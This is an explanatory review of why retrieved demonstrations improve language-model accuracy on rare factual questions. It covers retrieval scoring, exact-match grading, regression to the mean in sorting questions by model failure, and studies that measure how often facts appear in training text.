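# Why retrieved examples help language models most on long-tail factual questions

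## Long-tail questions, demonstrations and retrieval

Large language models pick up many facts while learning to predict the next word in very large collections of text. Researchers test for those facts with short questions. Accuracy tends to rise when the model first reads a few solved questions, and to rise further when a search picks solved questions similar to the new one. The gain appears to be largest on questions that the model gets wrong on its own. Yu, Bao and colleagues report in *Dynamic Uncertainty Ranking* (2024) that GPT-4 answered 46% of these correctly when given five examples chosen by keyword search. Researchers often treat them as long-tail questions, which ask about facts that appear rarely in the training text. The result seems odd at first, because the solved examples are usually about other people and places.

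### Facts stored in a model's weights

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The model's parametric knowledge consists of the facts stored in those weights, which are available without supporting text in the prompt. How well the weights store a fact depends heavily on how often the training text repeats it.

Part of the reason is how models are trained. Each time a fact appears in the training data, the weights shift slightly towards reproducing it. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that the expected size of this shift is proportional to the fact's frequency. A rare fact produces few such shifts, and later updates from more common material can overwrite them.

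Crowding may matter as well. A model has to represent more facts than it has independent directions to put them in, so the representations overlap and interfere. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, treat recall as a contest between signal and noise: frequency strengthens the signal, and a larger model has less noise. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored the references for accuracy. Across 16 models of known size, this formula accounted for 60% of the variance:

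quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of weights in the model, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a stand-in for how often the training text covers it. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from 100 works to 1,000 helps as much, inside the brackets, as going from 100,000 to a million. Smith and colleagues are cautious about the interference explanation because their data fit this curve but could also fit others.

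For some facts, a model also has only repetition to rely on. No rule connects a person to a birthday, so a model that has seen the date once has little basis for preferring it to the 364 wrong ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a lower bound on the error rate from this. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, a model straight after its initial training should give false answers on at least 20% of birthdays. Birthplaces are a little easier to guess, since a Norwegian surname makes a Norwegian town more likely.

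### Prompts with and without solved examples

A prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, established the terms that researchers still use. Zero-shot prompting gives the model an instruction or a bare question. Few-shot prompting also gives it a small number of solved examples, called demonstrations. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 demonstrations, while later work on factual questions commonly uses four or five. Neither method changes the model's weights.

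With slightly simplified symbols, Yu and colleagues write such a prompt as

P = π(q₁, a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ π(qₖ, aₖ) ⊕ π(q*, ·)

Here q₁ to qₖ are the demonstration questions, a₁ to aₖ their answers, and q* the test question. The template π turns a question-answer pair into text, for instance "Question: … Answer: The answer is …". The sign ⊕ joins pieces of text end to end, and the dot marks the blank the model fills. When k is zero, only the last piece remains and the prompt is zero-shot.

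*In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the early practice of writing the k pairs by hand or drawing them at random, then using the same set for every test question. With retrieved demonstrations, a new search for each test question selects the pairs from a candidate pool of solved examples. The pool is often the training portion of the dataset that supplies the test questions.

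Take an invented lighthouse engineer, Oskar Brennholt, whose birthplace is the Norwegian town of Kragerø. Four prompts could put the same question about him.

| Prompt | Full text |
|---|---|
| No context | Question: In which town was the lighthouse engineer Oskar Brennholt born? Answer: |
| Random demonstrations | Question: Who wrote *Middlemarch*? Answer: The answer is George Eliot. Question: What is the chemical symbol for tin? Answer: The answer is Sn. Question: In which town was the lighthouse engineer Oskar Brennholt born? Answer: |
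| Retrieved demonstrations | Question: In which town was the bridge engineer Nils Aaker born? Answer: The answer is Larvik. Question: What is the birthplace of the harbour builder Jens Moe? Answer: The answer is Arendal. Question: In which town was the lighthouse engineer Oskar Brennholt born? Answer: |
| Retrieved passage | Oskar Brennholt (1841–1909), a native of Kragerø, designed eleven lighthouses on the Skagerrak coast. Question: In which town was the lighthouse engineer Oskar Brennholt born? Answer: |

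With no context, the model has only the question and its own weights, and it may reply with a whole sentence or a paragraph. The random demonstrations show it a format, in which a question is followed by a few fixed words and then only a name or symbol. The retrieved demonstrations also show that the answer should be a town, probably one on the Norwegian coast, which would improve even a blind guess. Only the passage contains anything about Brennholt, so it lets the model find the answer by reading instead of relying on memory.

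A system retrieves a passage because it may state the answer, and a demonstration because it is a similar problem with its solution. That solution may contain no facts that help answer the test question.

Retrieving passages and retrieving solved examples, or demonstrations, are both called retrieval augmentation. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), retrieval-augmented generation means supplying a model with Wikipedia passages. *Dr.ICL* (2023) uses the heading "Retrieval Augmented Demonstrations" for a section on solved examples, and *MateICL* (2025) moves from retrieved "external information" to retrieved examples within a single paragraph. The two are also confused when evidence is cited. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) found that retrieving Wikipedia paragraphs helped especially with rare facts. Yu and colleagues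 cite that finding as one about retrieving "relevant examples", and then retrieve solved questions. The finding is good evidence for retrieving passages, but the effect of demonstrations has to be tested separately.

### How a search ranks the candidates

The same search methods serve for passages and demonstrations. BM25, the standard keyword formula, scores a text D against a question Q by adding up a contribution from each word w of the question:

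score(Q, D) = Σ IDF(w) · f(w, D) · (c + 1) / [ f(w, D) + c · (1 − b + b · |D| / L) ]

The count f(w, D) is the number of times the word w occurs in the text D, |D| is the text's length, L is the average text length in the collection, and c and b are constants. Because of the fraction, each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before, and long texts don't score higher just for being long. Inverse document frequency (IDF) gives rare words more weight. It equals ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)), where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word.

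When a text of average length contains a word once, the fraction equals 1, so the word contributes its IDF. Suppose that in a pool of 1,000 solved questions, 4 contain "lighthouse", 12 contain "engineer", 60 contain "town" and 120 contain "born". Their IDFs are 5.4, 4.4, 2.8 and 2.1, respectively.

A dense retriever compares meanings instead of words. One neural network turns the question into a vector, a list of numbers, and another does the same for each candidate. The retriever usually scores each candidate by the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results. Real vectors have hundreds of positions with no readable meaning. A simplified example could have just two, one for "asks for a birthplace" and one for "concerns coastal engineering", with the Brennholt question at (0.9, 0.4).

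| Candidate question | BM25 score | Vector | Dense score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which engineer built the third Eddystone lighthouse? | 4.4 + 5.4 = 9.8 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.45 |
| In which town was the bridge engineer Nils Aaker born? | 2.8 + 4.4 + 2.1 = 9.3 | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.89 |
| What is the birthplace of the harbour builder Jens Moe? | 0 | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.93 |

The BM25 scores leave out small words such as "the" and treat all three questions as average in length. BM25 ranks the Eddystone question first because "lighthouse" is rare, although that question asks for a person. It misses the harbour builder entirely because "birthplace" doesn't exactly match "town" or "born". The dense retriever reverses the order. Real dense retrievers give less clear-cut results than this, but in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) found that theirs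 beat BM25 by 9 to 19 percentage points at placing a suitable passage in the top 20. Researchers call this kind of measure recall@k, the share of questions for which the answer appears in the top k retrieved texts. In this case, k is 20.

### Exact match and the two meanings of "long-tail"

Most studies of open factual questions mark answers by exact match. A script converts the model's answer and the reference answers to lower case, removes punctuation and articles, and gives credit only if the model's answer is then identical to one of the references. If the reference is "Kragerø", the script accepts "Kragerø." but rejects "He was born in Kragerø, Norway", although both are right. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) compared exact match with human judgement on 301 questions from a standard benchmark. With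 zero-shot prompting, InstructGPT scored 12.6% by exact match, while human judges, who could use a search engine, accepted 71.4% of the same answers.

That gap affects which questions count as long-tail, because researchers use the term in two ways. One definition is based on rarity in text. Kandpal and colleagues count the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, these are the documents that name both Dante and Florence. A question with few such documents is long-tail, regardless of how any model answers it.

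The other definition is based on the model's own errors. Yu and colleagues call a question easy if GPT-4 answers it correctly in zero-shot prompting and hard if it does not, and they treat the hard ones as likely long-tail cases. This avoids having to count documents in GPT-4's training data, which nobody outside OpenAI can do. *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) also defines the tail by a model's behaviour, but it uses a graded measure, treating statements as long-tail when a trained model assigns them low probability.

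The definitions can classify the same question differently. A model might answer a yes-or-no question about an obscure medical trial correctly by luck, and the question would then count as easy. It might also give Dante's birthplace in a long sentence and fail exact match, so that a question about a well-known fact would count as hard. Kamalloo and colleagues report that judges accepted roughly two thirds of InstructGPT's zero-shot answers that had failed exact match. Its successors may answer more tersely, but a set of questions labelled "hard" by exact match can still contain many that the model was able to answer.

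### Three explanations for the gain

The simplest explanation for why demonstrations help is that they show the form of the answer. Form here includes the label space (the possible types of answer), the input distribution (the kind of text the questions come from) and the sequence format (the repeated pairing of question and answer). Yu and colleagues name these as possible sources of the gain, citing earlier experiments that altered each of them. Brown and colleagues suspected something similar about GPT-3. Few-shot prompting raised its score from 14.4% to 41.5% on the WebQuestions dataset but only from 64.3% to 71.2% on TriviaQA, and they suggested that the style of the WebQuestions material was unfamiliar to the model.

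Kamalloo and colleagues provide a better test because they ran InstructGPT both without demonstrations and with 64 randomly drawn ones. With the demonstrations, its exact-match score rose by 21.3 points to 33.9%, while its score from the judges rose by 4.4 points to 75.8%. About four fifths of the exact-match gain on those questions therefore came from how the answers were worded. Retrieved demonstrations may do something more than these random ones did.

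Retrieved examples might help the model recall a fact that it has stored but does not produce when asked directly. Models seem to store many such facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the original text up to the point where the fact appears. They counted it as recalled only if the model could answer four separate questions about it, two of them in reverse (from the answer back to the subject). For facts from little-visited pages, Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% and could directly recall 63.3% of those. For popular pages, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%. Some of the gap between storage and recall exists because the recall test is stricter, but that test was equally strict for rare and popular facts, and recall was still 21 points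 lower for the rare ones.

Recall can also improve without new information. Letting the models reason before answering recovered many stored facts, and *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that further training on a model's own occasional correct answers makes it give those answers reliably. Neither study tested demonstrations, so it is a conjecture that retrieved examples improve recall too. Calderon and colleagues also found that rephrasing a question made no significant difference, which suggests that if demonstrations do improve recall, they do so through more than familiar wording.

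The remaining possibility is that the demonstrations supply the fact. For example, the pool may contain the question "Which engineer from Kragerø designed eleven lighthouses?" with the answer "Oskar Brennholt". If a test question asks for the same fact, a good retriever will find this example, and the demonstration will then work exactly as a passage does. This is most likely where the pool and the test questions come from the same source and cover the same people.

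It can be hard to tell from a single case how demonstrations help. In one example from Yu and colleagues, GPT-4 had to say what sort of thing "Outlaw" is. It wrongly answered "film" after five demonstrations about countries, regions and jurisdictions, but correctly answered "wooden roller coaster" after five that classified other names as a hotel, a railway station and several municipalities. None of the demonstrations mentioned a roller coaster, so they did not supply the fact. They did not correct the form of the answer either, since "film" already had the right form. The hotel and the station may have tilted GPT-4 towards things one can visit, or they may have helped it recall a ride it had read about, but this example can't distinguish between the two explanations.

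## Tests that sort questions by whether the model fails without context

Several explanations could fit a single answer about a roller coaster, but results over many questions can narrow them down. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on five datasets in a study that appeared in October 2024 and in the NAACL conference proceedings in April 2025. Each dataset had a candidate pool of up to 1,000 solved examples, and the pool for one about climate change held only 50. GPT-4 answered the test questions both zero-shot and with five demonstrations. The researchers ran each test three times with different random seeds and averaged the scores.

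They then looked separately at the easy and hard questions. The hard questions were those GPT-4 had failed with zero-shot prompting, so accuracy on them started at 0%. Five random demonstrations raised it to 29.17%, and five retrieved by BM25 raised it to 46.12%. When a GPT model reordered BM25's results before the top five were chosen, accuracy reached 48.03%. The researchers' own ranker, trained on GPT-4's right and wrong answers, achieved the highest accuracy, 53.99%. Similarity mattered, but random demonstrations alone produced nearly two thirds of BM25's gain.

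Yu and colleagues also counted how often GPT-4's answer changed between zero and five BM25 demonstrations. It changed on 21.84% of the questions, and 87.18% of those were hard. Hard questions with a changed answer therefore made up about 19.0% of all questions, and easy ones about 2.8%. If every change was from wrong to right or from right to wrong, the demonstrations corrected roughly seven answers for each one they made wrong, and accuracy should have risen by about 16.2 points. Average accuracy across the datasets rose by 16.9 points, from 56.3% to 73.2%, so the assumption seems about right.

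### What random and similar demonstrations each add

Scores for whole datasets don't depend on how the questions are sorted, and they help separate the effects of form and similarity. Random demonstrations come from the same dataset as the test question, so they show the dataset's usual wording and kinds of answer, but they have no special connection to the question itself. The gain from zero-shot prompting to random demonstrations therefore comes mostly from form, and replacing the random examples with BM25's choices adds similarity.

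| Dataset | Task | Zero-shot | Random | BM25 | Zero-shot to random | Random to BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx | Complete a fact drawn from Wikipedia | 42.6% | 57.1% | 62.1% | +14.5 | +5.0 |
| Natural Questions | Answer a question from a search engine user | 44.2% | 46.8% | 55.0% | +2.6 | +8.2 |
| PubMedQA | Answer a medical research question about a given text | 72.9% | 78.2% | 78.9% | +5.3 | +0.7 |
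| eval-climate | Classify a tweet's stance on climate change | 46.3% | 66.3% | 82.6% | +20.0 | +16.3 |
| ethos-national | Detect hate speech about national origin | 75.6% | 75.2% | 87.5% | −0.4 | +12.3 |

The large first step on T-REx probably reflects the odd form of its questions. A typical question is a name, a separator and a relation, such as "Outlaw" followed by "instance of", rather than a full sentence. The reference answers use the fixed labels of a database, such as "commune of France", so "French commune" would fail exact match. Without demonstrations, GPT-4 has to guess that it should classify the name and also how the database words its classes. Any five examples from the dataset show much of this. Examples with the same relation show more, so part of the 5-point gain from similarity may also come from showing the expected format.

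Natural Questions has fewer conventions to learn because its questions are ordinary English. Random demonstrations added only 2.6 points, little more than the variation between runs (standard deviations of 1.9 points without demonstrations and 1.4 with random ones). The older InstructGPT gained far more from random examples on this dataset, but Kamalloo and colleagues found that it scored only 14.6% without examples on the full test set. GPT-4 already scored 44.2% without them, so it was presumably answering briefly enough to match the references. The further 8.2 points from BM25 are therefore the best sign in these results that similar examples do more than fix the wording. They might help GPT-4 recall the fact or narrow down the plausible answers, or they might contain the answer.

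On PubMedQA, similarity made almost no difference, only 0.7 points, or about four of the 500 test questions. Each prompt on this dataset includes a passage about the relevant research, and the model must answer yes, no or maybe. Knowing that the answer to a similar medical question was "yes" reveals little about the answer to the current one.

Similarity helped most on the two datasets that ask GPT-4 to classify short pieces of text. These datasets account for two thirds of the average gain from replacing random demonstrations with ones retrieved by BM25. Deciding whether a comment is hate speech requires little recall of rare facts. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) likewise places hate speech classification among tasks that depend on understanding the given text, and country-capital questions among those that depend on stored knowledge. A retrieved comment with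 its label shows GPT-4 how people judged similar wording, and it can copy their judgement. On T-REx and Natural Questions, which test stored facts, form added 8.6 points on average and similarity added 6.6.

### Hard questions can only improve

If questions are grouped by whether the model failed them earlier, one group starts at 0% accuracy and the other at 100%, so any change must raise the first or lower the second. Some change in both groups will occur even if the demonstrations are useless, because some of the earlier results were due to luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Regression to the mean* (2005), a guide in an epidemiology journal, warns that the effect is more noticeable when measurements contain more error and when researchers follow up only a subgroup selected by its first result.

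The ethos-national scores illustrate the risk. Random demonstrations lowered GPT-4's overall accuracy by 0.4 points, or about one of the 298 test questions, so for nearly every hard question it now answered correctly, it must have got an easy one wrong. A chart of only the hard questions would still show an improvement.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It has a 0.9 chance of answering each of 500 strong questions correctly and a 0.3 chance on each of 500 weak ones, so its expected accuracy is 60%. On the first run it fails 50 strong questions and 350 weak ones, and a researcher labels these 400 questions hard. The researcher then asks all 1,000 questions again with the same prompt. The model now correctly answers 45 of the 50 strong questions and 105 of the 350 weak ones it had failed. Accuracy rises from 0% to 37.5% on the "hard" questions and falls from 100% to 75% on the 600 "easy"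 ones it passed the first time, while overall accuracy stays at 60%.

Now suppose the second prompt contains demonstrations that do raise accuracy by 5 points. They might help every question equally, or only the strong ones.

| Change before the second run | Failed the first time | Passed the first time | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 75.0% | 60% |
| Every question's chance rises by 0.05 | 42.5% | 80.0% | 65% |
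| Strong questions rise from 0.9 to 1.0, weak ones stay at 0.3 | 38.75% | 82.5% | 65% |

In the last row, the demonstrations help only on questions that the model could usually answer without them. Yet accuracy on the hard group appears to rise by almost 39 points, while accuracy on the easy group appears to fall. Someone who compared only these changes would wrongly conclude that the demonstrations helped with the facts the model knew least.

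More generally, let p be the model's chance of answering a given question correctly on one run, and let E stand for the average over all questions. If nothing changes between the runs, the expected accuracy on the second is

failed the first time: E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p]

passed the first time: E[p²] / E[p]

The share of questions that move from wrong to right is E[p(1 − p)], and so is the share that move from right to wrong. If the model's answers never vary, p is always 0 or 1 and both shares are zero. The illusion grows as more questions have p near 0.5.

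This symmetry offers a rough check on GPT-4's results. Luck alone would have moved equal numbers of questions in each direction, but BM25 demonstrations moved 19.0% from wrong to right and only 2.8% from right to wrong. If all of those losses were bad luck, we would expect an equal number of lucky gains, or about 6% of the hard questions, which is small next to 46%. The true share of lucky gains could be higher, since helpful demonstrations would also prevent some losses, but luck is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

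Tests of other models suggest effects of a similar size. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to four small models, ten times each, with some randomness in the choice of words. If each model were asked again the questions it failed on a single run, Qwen 3 would get about 2% right and Llama 3.1 about 10%, as calculated from the consistency of their answers. Those models saw an identical prompt each time. Adding demonstrations changes the prompt, which could shift some answers for reasons unrelated to what the examples contain.

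Cacioli also compared successive versions of each model and found the same lopsided pattern. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 overall. Cacioli excluded questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong. Of the 454 remaining questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly at most 20% of the time, 163 reliably improved and none got worse. Of the 187 it had answered correctly at least 80% of the time, 105 got worse and none improved. Cacioli attributes the direction of these changes to regression towards the middle, although some subjects also gained or lost for other reasons. Removing the randomness by having the models always choose the most likely word doesn't solve the problem, because a quarter of the apparent changes between single runs of this kind were not reliable over ten samples.

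The effect appears in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which accepted only questions that several leading models had failed or, for multiple-choice questions, on which they had done worse than chance. On the finished set, GPT-4o still scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute such scores to noise, including inconsistent guesses, and warn against reading small rises above zero as progress. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) shows similar caution when it compares people with models on different sets of questions that people wrote to make models fail. It compares only which categories each finds difficult, not their accuracy.

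This doesn't cast doubt on the 16.9-point rise in GPT-4's average accuracy, because asking again leaves the expected total unchanged. But it is unclear which questions benefited. The rise has to come from questions GPT-4 got wrong the first time, since the others had no room to improve. Some of these may be about facts it had barely stored, while others it might have answered correctly on a second try.

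### Wrong answers that do not reveal a missing fact

Even a question that GPT-4 fails every time may not involve a rare fact. Three of the five datasets have only a few possible answers, which makes lucky corrections more likely. With two options, any change to a wrong answer corrects it, and with three, a random change corrects it half the time.

Yu and colleagues give an example of how easily such answers change. A PubMedQA question asks whether a practising surgeon can reliably detect early lymphedema, a swelling caused by a build-up of fluid. GPT-4 correctly answered "maybe" after one demonstration about coaching cancer patients, and again after another about binge drinking in pregnancy. It switched to "no" when the prompt also included a question about breast cancer drugs and heart disease. The passage about lymphedema was in the prompt each time. Yu and colleagues call the added example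 misleading, but it's hard to see what knowledge any of these examples added or removed.

The multiple-choice datasets also have a large influence on the average for hard questions. The overall scores give a minimum for each dataset if we assume that BM25 demonstrations never turned a correct answer to an easy question into a wrong one. GPT-4 corrected at least 68% of the hard questions about climate tweets and 49% of those about hate speech, compared with 34% for T-REx, 22% for PubMedQA and 19% for Natural Questions. The actual figure is higher for any dataset where GPT-4 got some easy questions wrong with the demonstrations, so the order could change. Still, the 46% average across the five datasets is a poor estimate of how often retrieved demonstrations fix a factual error.

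On the open-ended datasets, exact match can also mark a correct answer wrong, making it seem that GPT-4 doesn't know the fact. Kamalloo and colleagues describe an answer that failed because it was "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" and the reference was "1995". Another answer correctly gave "Jicheng" as a former name of Beijing, but the reference listed only "Peking". Demonstrations can easily fix the Jordan answer by showing that a date is enough. They would then appear to have supplied a long-tail fact that the model had already given without them.

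How often this happens depends on the model and the prompt. It accounted for about two thirds of InstructGPT's zero-shot failures. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), which tested retrieved passages, long-winded correct answers and partial matches made up only 7–8% of failures. That study still labels a question "unknown" if the model fails a single run without context, scored by exact match, and by this test its smallest model "knew" only 11 questions.

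A more lenient automatic marker can introduce errors of its own. Kamalloo and colleagues scored the same InstructGPT answers in four ways, and the apparent effect of 64 random demonstrations changed sign:

| Marker | Zero-shot | With demonstrations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 12.6% | 33.9% | +21.3 |
| Human judges | 71.4% | 75.8% | +4.4 |
| Trained model that compares the answer with the reference | 63.5% | 59.5% | −4.0 |
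| InstructGPT as judge | 77.1% | 67.8% | −9.3 |

The zero-shot answers tended to be long and include extra claims. Human judges rejected 86 of them, and 47 of those contained information the judges could not trace to a source. As judges, InstructGPT accepted 30 of these 47 as correct and GPT-4 accepted 9. A study that sorts questions with a language model as the judge could therefore make the opposite mistake from exact match and count a question as known when the answer was made up.

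Yu and colleagues suggest that the label space, input distribution and sequence format may all have contributed to the improvement, but they did not test any of the three. They also say that their method can't help when the relevant knowledge is in neither the training text nor the candidate pool. The retrieved examples may therefore help the model recall a fact from training or supply the fact directly, and we can't tell which from the easy and hard scores.

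### Better ways to sort the questions

The simplest remedy is to ask each question several times without demonstrations, then use some of those runs to sort the questions and the others as the baseline. In the worked example, the baseline would then be 37.5% instead of 0% for questions that failed the first time, and 75% instead of 100% for those that passed. If demonstrations help every question by 5 points, the measured gain is 5 points in both groups. If they help only the strong questions, the measured gain is 1.25 points in the failed group and 7.5 in the passed group. The misleading pattern disappears, although each group still contains both strong and weak questions.

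Running each question more times sorts the questions more accurately. A question that a model answers correctly 30% of the time has a 70% chance of failing a single run, but only about a 6% chance of failing eight in a row. *When to Trust Context* (2025) uses 32 answers per question. It labels a question "highly known" if at least 85% of them are correct, "maybe known" if at least 30% but less than 85% are, "weakly known" if less than 30% are, and "unknown" only if all 32 are wrong. The sorting prompt also contains four demonstrations, which should reduce failures caused by the form of the answer. A fixed set of demonstrations would suit a study of retrieved ones, because the baseline would already include most of the benefit of knowing what an answer should look like.

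A model may contain a fact even if it repeatedly fails to produce it. *Inside-Out* (2025) collected 1,000 answers to each question, and for 56% of the questions every answer was wrong. For some of these questions, measurements inside the model ranked the correct answer above the wrong ones, even though the model almost never produced it. Repeated sampling can identify facts that a model doesn't express, but researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on the model's answers to find out whether those facts are rare.

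Some recent studies sort questions without using the model's failures. *NanoKnow* (2026) counts the training documents that support each answer, then compares accuracy with and without retrieved passages at each level of frequency. *TILES* (2026) groups business tasks by whether a model could have learned the answer in training. Retrieved context added 64.3 points on tasks whose answers could not have been in the training data, 18.1 on tasks based on public information, and 0.5 on control tasks whose prompts already included all the necessary information. Because the tasks weren't grouped by whether a model failed them, regression to the mean can't explain the difference. However, the control tasks had little room for improvement, since models already scored about 96% on them without the extra context.

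Calderon and colleagues combined both remedies by taking eight answers to each question, requiring most of the gradable ones to be correct, and using Wikipedia page views as a separate measure of rarity. Among facts that Gemini-3-Pro had stored, letting the model reason before answering raised recall by 20.1 points for the least-viewed fifth of pages and by 11.3 points for the most-viewed fifth. The sorting didn't create the larger gain for rare facts, but recall of the popular facts was already 84.6%, which left much less room to improve. Reasoning recovered about 73% of the popular facts that the model had failed to recall directly, compared with 55% of the rare ones. Whether it helped most with rare facts depends on whether one counts points gained or the share of failures corrected.

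None of these better-designed studies set out to test demonstrations, where the same question would arise. A direct test would group factual questions by rarity and ask each one many times with no demonstrations, with random ones and with retrieved ones. Human judges, or an automatic marker checked against them, would score the answers. Researchers would compare random and retrieved demonstrations at each level of rarity, measuring the difference both in points and as a share of the remaining errors, to see whether similarity is especially useful for rare facts.

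## Studies that measure how rare a fact is

Researchers with access to a model's training text can measure how rare a fact is by counting how often it appears there, which is more reliable than judging rarity by the model's mistakes. Kandpal and colleagues did this in 2022 for two families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Both families are long out of date, but studies of the long tail still build on this work.

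### Counting the documents behind a fact

People word the same fact in many ways, so searching the training text for a fixed sentence would miss most statements of it. Kandpal and colleagues instead used an entity linker, a program that finds names in a text and matches each one to a database entry, so that "Florence" and "City of Florence" count as the same place. Running it over 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

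They also ran the entity linker on the questions and answers in TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For each question, they took the most common entity among the accepted answers and the entity in the question that appeared with it in the most training documents. The question's count is the number of training documents that mention both. They discarded questions with a count of zero because a linking error was the most likely cause. The study therefore doesn't cover facts that are absent from the training text.

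A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. To find out how often this happens, the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. They found that 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information. The paper counts both groups in its figure of about 60% precision. If only the first group counts, a question with ten matching documents has about three that state the fact. Errors of this size could easily reverse the order of two questions with 10 and 20 matching documents, but are unlikely to reverse the order of two with 10 and 10,000.

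Over that wider range, accuracy rose steeply. BLOOM-176B, which has 176 billion weights, correctly answered 25% of TriviaQA questions with about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. GPT-Neo models showed the same trend, as did both model families on Natural Questions. The number of documents mentioning the question's entity also predicted accuracy overall, as did the number mentioning the answer. But neither count predicted accuracy on questions where fewer than five documents mentioned both. A model seems to need text that connects the two, even when each appears often on its own.

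*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) made the counts more precise by labelling every mention of an entity in the English Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team" or "he". It then trained models with up to a billion weights on that text alone. The number of text chunks that mention both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than the count for either one, and better than the subject's Wikipedia page views. Even this count predicted accuracy only loosely. During training, the largest model forgot about 5% of the facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times, and learned about 8% of those that had appeared ten times or fewer.

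### Whether rarity causes the errors

Kandpal and colleagues used human answers to Natural Questions to test whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. Some of the questions had been answered by five people who had read the relevant text, so the researchers could mark one person's answer against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers suspect that questions about obscure subjects tend to be simple, and that the articles about them are shorter and easier to search. The comparison is uneven because the people had the text in front of them and the models had to answer without it.

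Retraining a model gives more direct evidence. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a large collection of English web pages. They then chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band (1 to 10 relevant documents, 10 to 100, and so on), deleted all the documents relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Deletion made little difference on questions that had few, because both models did badly on them.

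The deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. Comparing the two models only on the affected questions doesn't correct for this. Training a third model after deleting a random 30% of the documents would have measured the general decline. But a slight general decline is unlikely to explain a large drop on common facts, and the simplest explanation is that the first model had learned those facts from the deleted documents.

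Next, the researchers gave GPT-Neo models the text that the people had seen, a 300-word extract from the right Wikipedia page. Accuracy rose sharply, most of all on rare facts, and the models now did slightly better on rare facts than on common ones, as people had. In a more realistic test, they used BM25 to find three Wikipedia paragraphs for each question. The right paragraph was somewhat harder to find for rare facts, but the paragraphs raised accuracy at every level of frequency, again with the largest gains on the rarest facts.

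The prompts without passages each contained four demonstrations, drawn from a small held-out set, and the researchers report similar trends with other numbers of demonstrations. The models had therefore seen what an answer should look like, but BLOOM-176B still gave wrong answers to three quarters of the questions with about 10 documents. The demonstrations did not close the gap between rare and common facts in these models.

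That finding is limited as evidence about demonstrations. Every published curve for questions without passages uses four demonstrations, so readers can't tell whether they helped more with rare facts or with common ones. The researchers also used the same sort of example for every question and did not search for similar ones. They retrieved only Wikipedia text, although Yu and colleagues later cited the result to support retrieving examples.

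### Page views and PopQA

Counting documents is slow even when the training text is public. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used a faster measure, the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. They found that existing question sets mostly concerned well-known subjects, so they made their own, PopQA. They produced its approximately 14,000 questions by sampling facts from Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia, and fitting them into templates such as "In what city was … born?". The facts cover 16 relationships, including birthplace, occupation, author and capital.

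PopQA's scoring was more lenient than exact match. An answer counted as correct if any part of it matched an accepted answer, so a model that replied with a full sentence could still get credit. Failures on PopQA are therefore less likely to come from the wording of the answer.

For almost every relationship, models were more accurate on popular subjects. The correlation between popularity and a correct answer was about 0.4 for the strongest GPT-3 model and about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo. The correlation also depended on how easy the answer was to guess. Questions about a subject's country showed no trend, apparently because a name often reveals the country. On questions about colour, models tended to answer "red". A model can therefore score well on an obscure subject without having stored anything about it. Demonstrations that show which answers are common could improve such guesses.

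Mallen and colleagues then added one Wikipedia paragraph to each prompt. When given paragraphs from the dense retriever Contriever, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion weights beat GPT-3 without paragraphs on the 4,000 least popular questions. On popular subjects, GPT-3 gained little from the paragraphs and sometimes did worse with them. To find out why, the researchers grouped the questions by whether GPT-3 had answered correctly with and without a paragraph. The figures in brackets give recall@1, here the share of questions in each group whose retrieved paragraph contained the answer.

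| | Correct with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without it | 24% of questions (0.83) | 10% (0.14) |
| Wrong without it | 17% (0.88) | 49% (0.11) |

Adding retrieved paragraphs changed the model's answer from wrong to right on 17% of the questions and from right to wrong on 10%, for a net gain of 7 points. Some answers would have changed by chance, but chance would not explain why 88% of the paragraphs in the first group contained the correct answer, compared with 14% in the second.

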